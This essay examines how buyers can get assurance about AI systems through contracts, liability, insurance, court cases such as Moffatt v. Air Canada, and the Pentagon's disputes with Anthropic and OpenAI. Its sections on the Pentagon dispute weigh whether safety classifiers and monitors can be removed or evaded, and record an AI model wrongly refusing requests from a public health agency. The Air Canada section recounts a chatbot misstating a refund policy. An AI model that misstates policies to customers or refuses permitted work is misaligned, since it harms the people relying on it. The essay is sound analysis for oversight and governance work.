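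With a cap of $100,000, neither supplier takes the precaution, and regulation becomes the better choice despite the waste. In Shavell's 1983 model, combining regulation with liability is generally best when lawsuits create some incentive to take care, but not enough. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the riskiest parties will exceed it for fear of being sued. If the incentive from lawsuits is very weak, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

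### Suppliers who cannot pay

Removing the liability cap does not help if the supplier has no money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can lose only $30,000, they take no more care than if the harm were $30,000. Insurance also looks like poor value to them, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that somebody else would otherwise bear.

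The problem is milder when a party is liable only if it was careless. Proper care then removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely. A contract can do the same by naming a precaution and making the supplier liable only if that precaution was missing. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of a leak from 15% to 5%. With the $100,000 cap, a supplier liable for every leak saves $2,500 by taking the precaution, while one liable only for leaks without it saves 0.15 × 0.25 × $100,000 = $3,750. The drawback for the retailer is that it gets nothing for leaks that happen despite the precaution.

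Shavell also considers stronger remedies. The law can require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out small firms that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. In one of the paper's examples, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. The law can also extend liability to a company's owners or others with some control over it. A retailer could get much the same protection by asking a small supplier's parent company to guarantee the supplier's promises.

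### Incomplete contracts

No contract can cover everything that might happen, and economists call one with gaps an incomplete contract. Some gaps exist because neither side foresaw an event. For example, a contract that limits refunds to $200 may not cover a store-credit tool that the supplier adds later. Other gaps exist because a court couldn't verify whether someone had kept a promise. If the supplier promised that "the agent will use good judgement", the retailer would have great trouble proving a breach.

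When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the outcome tends to depend on who controls the asset involved. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for contract theory, built much of his work on this point. A supplier that hosts the refund agent can replace the model overnight unless the contract forbids it. A retailer that runs its own payment system keeps control of the $200 limit even if the contract doesn't mention it. The retailer can also agree with the supplier on a procedure for events it can't foresee, such as requiring its consent before the supplier adds any tool that gives away something of value.

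### What AI vendors promise

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general (software as a service, or SaaS). The figures come from TermScout, a company that evaluates and certifies contracts.

| Share of contracts in which | AI vendors | SaaS |
|---|---|---|
| the vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| the customer's liability has a cap | 38% | 44% |
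| the vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| the vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| the vendor claims rights to customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

A third of the AI vendors also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses, for claims that the product infringed somebody's intellectual property. Caps are about as common in AI contracts as in other software contracts, but AI vendors promise noticeably less in their warranties. Mack does not report how many AI contracts the sample contained or how large the caps are, and a cap of $10 million would create very different incentives from a cap of $10,000.

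Vendors argue that they can't give firm warranties because AI models are probabilistic. That is a fair reason not to warrant claim C, but a weak one for claim A, because code outside the model can enforce it. A supplier that has built the $200 limit into the payment system risks little by warranting it. If the supplier refuses, the retailer might reasonably wonder whether the limit is only an instruction to the model.

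Standard terms that users accept without negotiation offer still less assurance. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently made users responsible for checking that the output was correct and lawful. Several, including those of Cursor and Replit, required users to compensate the provider for certain legal claims. Treude objects that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it.

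Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the user had paid. With a $100 cap and the earlier figures for *d* and *q*, a precaution is worth $2.50 per user to the provider. Over a million users that would be $2.5 million, but only if a quarter of those harmed proved their claims, and few people sue over $100. OpenAI offered business customers an indemnity for the model's output, but not if they had disabled or ignored its safety features. That exception gives customers a reason to be careful too, but it also gives the two sides more to argue about after a loss.

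Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. None promised accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying users. All six let the provider change the service without notice and made users liable for the outputs. Mistral's terms for Le Chat also forbade customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

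Pandit and colleagues argue that many such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, which says that unfair terms do not bind consumers. A business like the retailer can't count on the same protection, so it has to bargain for better terms.

### Restrictions that vanish downstream

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, which is a problem for AI models that anyone can download. The developer may forbid certain uses in the licence, but the model then passes to people who adapt it, and from them to people who build it into applications. Google's licence for its Gemma models therefore requires anyone who passes on a model to include a copy of the terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) nevertheless found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people adapt models.

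*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures whether licence terms survive the last step, from model to software project. It compares the licences of popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, with those of some 136,000 GitHub projects whose code runs them. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it left out the model's restrictions. Those links include many models with no restrictions to lose. Where the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with limits on use, only 0.4% of projects kept a licence of that type.

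The headline figure depends on how one reads the licences. An EU compatibility table applied to the same links flagged only 3.2%, because it lacks rules for machine-learning licences. A missing licence doesn't show that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. But someone who never saw the restriction is unlikely to obey it, and the developer is unlikely to find out if they break it. Most of the conflicts look like carelessness, since a tool the researchers built could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of cases.

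Many developers don't try to restrict how their models are used. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, which rule out limits on how the model is used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found licences with such limits on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face. A retailer whose supplier built the refund agent on an open model therefore gets little assurance from the original developer's licence.

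### What insurers will cover

Insurance can provide the money that a small supplier lacks, but its effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's 1986 model, a party that must buy full cover takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't observe them, the party takes no care, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium is the same either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to take care if insurers can observe precautions, and to weaken those incentives if they can't.

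Many insurers are now declining to cover AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that AI already drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. A broad exclusion could therefore remove cover for ordinary work. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

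*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that claims could be disputed if an insurance policy doesn't mention AI. A retailer relying on its supplier's indemnity should therefore ask to see the supplier's policy, including the exclusions.

Some new companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million and wants to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk. This would meet Shavell's condition better than a yearly questionnaire, because the insurer could see what the agents do. But $10 million would cover only five leaks of the size in the earlier example, so customers should ask who else would pay claims.

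### Moffatt v. Air Canada

People can sometimes recover money without having negotiated a contract term. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. This is almost exactly the failure of claim C that the retailer has to worry about.

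Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a wrong that does not depend on a contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and an Air Canada employee had already admitted by email that the words were misleading.

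Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

Air Canada also relied on contract terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage. Those terms might have helped the airline, but it never gave the tribunal a copy, so this defence failed for lack of proof. Another company that produced its terms might win. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

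The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The order came 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the refund. That is a good result for a persistent customer with a screenshot, but it gives an airline only a weak incentive to avoid misleading customers. If one misled customer in a hundred took a claim this far and won the same amount, an airline would pay about C$8 for each customer it misled, compared with an average overcharge of C$651.

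## The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

A contract can also restrict the buyer. In early 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic insisted on written prohibitions, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier. OpenAI accepted looser wording and relied more on technical controls.

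### From the January memo to the March amendment

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon did not regard these restrictions as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

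That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction for a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

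On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. Defense One (2026) reported that his AI strategy memo required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid any use that the law allows.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

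The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. (The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for the wider ban.)

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed", as Jessica Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language about domestic surveillance on 2 March.

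### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The narrower statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that statute. She found that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

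The other statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, is broader. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that possible financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI purchasing during a war.

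On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

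The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The judges did disagree about the government's motive. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

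### How the two designs differ

Tillipman writes that Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions it could enforce. In practice, it had almost no way to enforce the existing ones. Judge Lin found that the limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut off a model after handing it over. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

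OpenAI made much the same criticism of its competitors, which it said had relied mainly on usage policies. It offered three other protections:

- The model runs only in the cloud, on servers in data centres, and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer.
- OpenAI runs a "safety stack", software around the model that includes classifiers, and can update it.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.

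| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and weapons | Two outright prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy |
| What the supplier can see | Neither prompts nor uses | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
| What the supplier can block | Nothing after delivery, beyond what the model has learned to refuse | Whatever its safety software catches |
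| What the supplier can do about a breach | Rely on its contract | End the contract |

### What OpenAI's clauses permit

OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes". It says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control in a given situation, the clause does not forbid the system from directing the weapon independently. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons.

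OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy can't weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for a requirement to test autonomous systems before deployment, but the phrase about human control has no date. The missing date soon became important in practice. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

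The original surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". It would have allowed monitoring under some constraint, and the Pentagon could have argued that phone-location records sold by a data broker were not private. The amendment of 2 March is clearly better. It explicitly covers commercially acquired data, and the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

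Under the amended clause, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman sees two ways to read the opening words. They may reinforce the ban by pointing to laws that support it, or they may limit the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the clause adds little. She leans towards the second reading because the rest of the agreement also relies on authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

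The mention of purchased data is some evidence for the first reading. US agencies have maintained that they may buy such data without a warrant, so a clause that banned only illegal surveillance would probably not cover those purchases. OpenAI could cite the mention of purchased data in a dispute, but the Pentagon would interpret the clause first and might already have acted on its interpretation.

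The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of 40 Americans. The analyst was investigating the foreigner, so the Pentagon could say that nobody intended domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that the word may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them. The amendment's second sentence doesn't help, since it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking.

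### Why contract remedies may come too late

Tillipman argues that a supplier to the government is badly placed to enforce even a perfectly worded clause. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, mostly in money. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules. Under these, the supplier has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. OpenAI has not said what kind of agreement it signed.

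Money would also be a poor remedy for illegal surveillance, since it would go to OpenAI, not to the people surveilled. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Terminating it would prevent future misuse of OpenAI's system but would not undo past misuse, and OpenAI would lose the business.

Anthropic might not be able to terminate its agreement. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

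She therefore thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, because software can stop a forbidden use as it happens. Anthropic's experience supports her view. Its prohibitions were in force for about two years, but it could not tell whether the Pentagon broke them.

### What OpenAI's technical controls can block

OpenAI says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. On weapons, it relies mainly on the models being deployed in the cloud. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, which the agreement does not provide for. On surveillance, it points to its safety stack, the contract and existing law, and adds that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. It expects its security-cleared staff to provide further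 assurance in both cases.

Keeping the model off edge devices is a built-in constraint as long as OpenAI controls where the model runs. It prevents a drone from carrying its own copy, but it doesn't by itself prevent a networked weapon from acting on instructions that a model sends from a data centre. A model can also influence an attack without controlling any weapon. For example, Claude reportedly proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir.

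The classifiers' behaviour, by contrast, is learned, and they have to judge something that may not appear in the text. Suppose a request asks for patterns in a million phone locations. If the data doesn't identify the owners, neither the classifier nor a cleared engineer reading the request could tell whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. Whether the request is lawful may also depend on a court order that neither has seen.

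Some of OpenAI's terms would be easier to enforce in code. For example, OpenAI could refuse to create accounts for the NSA, and the system could reject requests from anyone without an account. That check would not require judging the purpose of a request, though it would fail if another office passed the results to the NSA.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier that can interfere

The Pentagon also needs assurance, because a commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto".

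Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He also cited a later event, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

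Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think-tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the Pentagon depends on.

Judge Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, which contradicted the claim that it could switch Claude off. The government shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit took the risk more seriously. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that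 remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions.

This argument about updates is the stronger one, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But every large model is a black box, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others.

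OpenAI runs safety software around its model and can update that software while the Pentagon is using the system. If the Pentagon were mainly worried about suppliers interfering, OpenAI's design should trouble it more than Anthropic's. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable the model during an operation, but this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its controls. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful purposes".

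The companies and the Pentagon want assurances that can conflict. A supplier can't guarantee both that its system will block certain uses and that it will never block a lawful one, unless all of those uses are illegal. The text of OpenAI's agreement avoids this conflict by tying its limits to the law, but the published clauses don't specify which side prevails if OpenAI's software blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful.

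### Whether the Pentagon can have the controls removed

Hegseth's January memo suggests how the Pentagon would settle that question. Besides addressing contract language, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

Documents released in September are consistent with this. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes files that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of this update.

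An OpenAI spokesperson said the released file appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected that wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

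The file therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to weaken its safeguards. However, OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. The signed document also predates the classified agreement by three weeks, so it can't show what happened to the safety stack afterwards.

Customers have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. If military users sent a million lawful requests a month and safety software wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, 1,000 legitimate tasks would fail. But a supplier could reduce that number by either improving its classifiers or loosening them, so a low refusal rate could result from either change.

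OpenAI can say no, as it says it did with this clause, but its bargaining power depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace it. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If OpenAI's software blocks a request, a Pentagon official may be able to send it to another company's model.

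The presidential memorandum in June put more pressure on suppliers. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports that the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or materially modify" a military AI system without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that this settles the question of who controls a deployed system in the government's favor. Depending on how officials interpret "materially modify", OpenAI might need permission to tighten a classifier after discovering misuse. The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance but leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

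People outside the Pentagon and OpenAI can't inspect the classified deployment to check whether these controls still work. OpenAI says its design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That check may be independent of the Pentagon, but the public would still have to take OpenAI's word for the result. If OpenAI's cleared staff noticed a breach, they might be legally barred from describing it publicly.

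## What can be checked, by whom, and how well

Nobody outside the Pentagon and OpenAI can inspect their classified deployment. A refund agent doesn't require such secrecy, so a sceptical buyer, regulator or customer could examine the code that enforces a limit, an auditor's test results, or the records a court would use to decide a lawsuit. Some of these are far harder to examine than others, and the sceptic has to take something on trust with each.

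### Proving that a constraint holds

The most convincing evidence for a built-in constraint is a formal mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, with every step checked by another program. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part that controls a computer's memory and devices and keeps programs from interfering with one another. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems, because it leaves everything it can to ordinary programs running on top of it.

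In 2009, seL4's developers finished proving that its C code behaves only as the specification allows. They later proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data unless the access policy lets it) and confidentiality (a program can't learn another program's data without permission). For some processors they also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

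Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first proof of the kernel took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in under ten. It cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, which would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance than the proof.

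Checking the proof takes far less work than writing it. Anyone can download the kernel and its proofs and run the checker again. A sceptic doesn't have to read the proofs or trust the people who wrote them, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. But someone still has to read the theorem and its assumptions.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. On Arm processors, the proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code. They also assume that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are right, that the hardware works as documented, and that no device writes directly over the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Heiser adds that the proofs so far apply only to a single processor core.

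The known problems have come from these assumptions. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This is the developers' own account, but the code is public, so outsiders have been able to look for defects that would contradict it.

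AI is greatly reducing the effort needed to write proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof covers start-up code, assembly code and several cores running at once. It runs to about 1.6 million lines, which nobody had to read. The researchers also found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor, which matters because a valid proof based on a wrong model can still be wrong about the machine.

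Their main theorem limits what the system may print in response to certain commands, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. Claim A has the same form, since an agent that never paid a refund would satisfy it. The xv6 proof also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, and claim B depends on that kind of property.

The $200 rule is much simpler than a kernel, and Sankar and colleagues have proved that LeanGuard's checker applies its rules as written. The sceptic should therefore focus on the assumptions behind claim A. An engineer would need to confirm that every refund passes through the rule, that the agent can't forge an approval, and that the amounts in the order records are right.

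### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried seL4 in aircraft under a programme called HACMS. Its red team, a group of professional attackers, began with the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and broke in within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

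Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. They put the camera software in its own compartment, and seL4 let it reach anything else only through the channels in the design. A separate computer flew the helicopter. It ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, and it depended on the mission computer to protect it from outsiders.

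In February 2017, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight. The attackers had all the source code and documentation, and the researchers had given them full administrator rights over the camera's compartment. Another attack came from an infected USB device. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. DARPA (2025) writes that two test pilots were on board, because the project team had become confident enough to risk their lives.

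The exercise excluded some attacks from the start. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an enemy could always jam the radio, so they promised only that the aircraft would reject unauthorised commands, not that it would receive genuine ones. They also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft, so anyone who stole that user's credentials could have flown it. The rule for claim A has a similar limit, because it accepts any valid approval, even an unwise one.

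The red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of the helicopter or of a small quadcopter that went through the same process, even though it had more access than most real attackers would. But only one group did the testing, and the result can't show how much of the improvement came from seL4, because the engineers also rewrote code in a safer language and added new authentication. The proofs covered the kernel and some of the code connecting the components, so the conclusion that attackers cannot steer the helicopter rested partly on an informal argument.

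### Knowing which software is running

A proof about published code helps a customer only if they can tell whether the retailer's server runs that code, and remote attestation is one way to check. A chip in the server computes a digest of the software and signs it with a secret key. Someone elsewhere then checks the signature and compares the digest with one they trust.

The largest consumer example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly this sequence:

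1. Apple records the digest of every software release in a public log. Nobody can later remove an entry without detection.
2. Each server's security hardware allows only approved code to run and reports the digests of that code.
3. The user's phone checks the server's certificate and looks for the reported digests in the log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

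This check is free for users and doesn't require them to understand it, but someone else has to find out whether the logged software is any good. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, along with research tools and some of the source code. A phone may therefore accept a release for weeks before outside researchers can examine it.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which the security firm wrote before it could see any code, praises the design but notes that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Because Apple makes the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software, it could in principle certify an untrustworthy server. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware inspections, so users have to trust that process as well. Hardware flaws can also leak data, and Trail of Bits had earlier found one in some graphics chips, including Apple's, that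 let one program read another's AI output.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA chips, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google announced. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation for components that could leak user data will be based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who steals one vendor's keys should fail. Apple still decides which software its phones will accept.

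Attestation suits Apple's promise well because the phone can withhold the data until it has checked the server. The refund agent is a harder case because the retailer already holds Dana's order history, so her phone has nothing to withhold. A customer could also verify that one payment server applies the $200 rule, but that wouldn't rule out a second server that pays refunds without it. Someone with access to the retailer's bank records would have to check that all the refunds came from the verified server.

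A retailer that rents a model can't compute the model's digest, but with attestation the supplier's hardware could report it, so the retailer would know when the model had changed. The retailer still wouldn't know whether the new model states the refund policy correctly.

### How far clean tests go

To learn about claim C, someone has to test the agent and count its mistakes. Suppose that the agent misstates the policy in a fraction *p* of its replies and that an auditor checks *n* independent replies. The chance that all of them are correct is

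(1 − *p*)^*n*

If they are all correct, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which such a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value that gives exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show an error rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 correct replies in a row. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. If one reply is wrong, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 replies instead of 299.

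If a person needs two minutes to judge a reply, 299 replies take about ten hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. The larger sample would also need every request the refund agent receives in 110 days, and the supplier could replace the model before the auditor finished.

The bound holds only if the sample resembles real use, the replies are independent and the judge's verdicts are correct. Three hundred variations on ten questions are closer to ten independent tests than to 300. If the judge flags only 80% of the wrong replies, 299 clean verdicts support a rate below 1.25% rather than below 1%.

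Confirming by testing that failures are very rare takes impractically long. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, published the classic versions of this argument in 1993. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with airliners, which may have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

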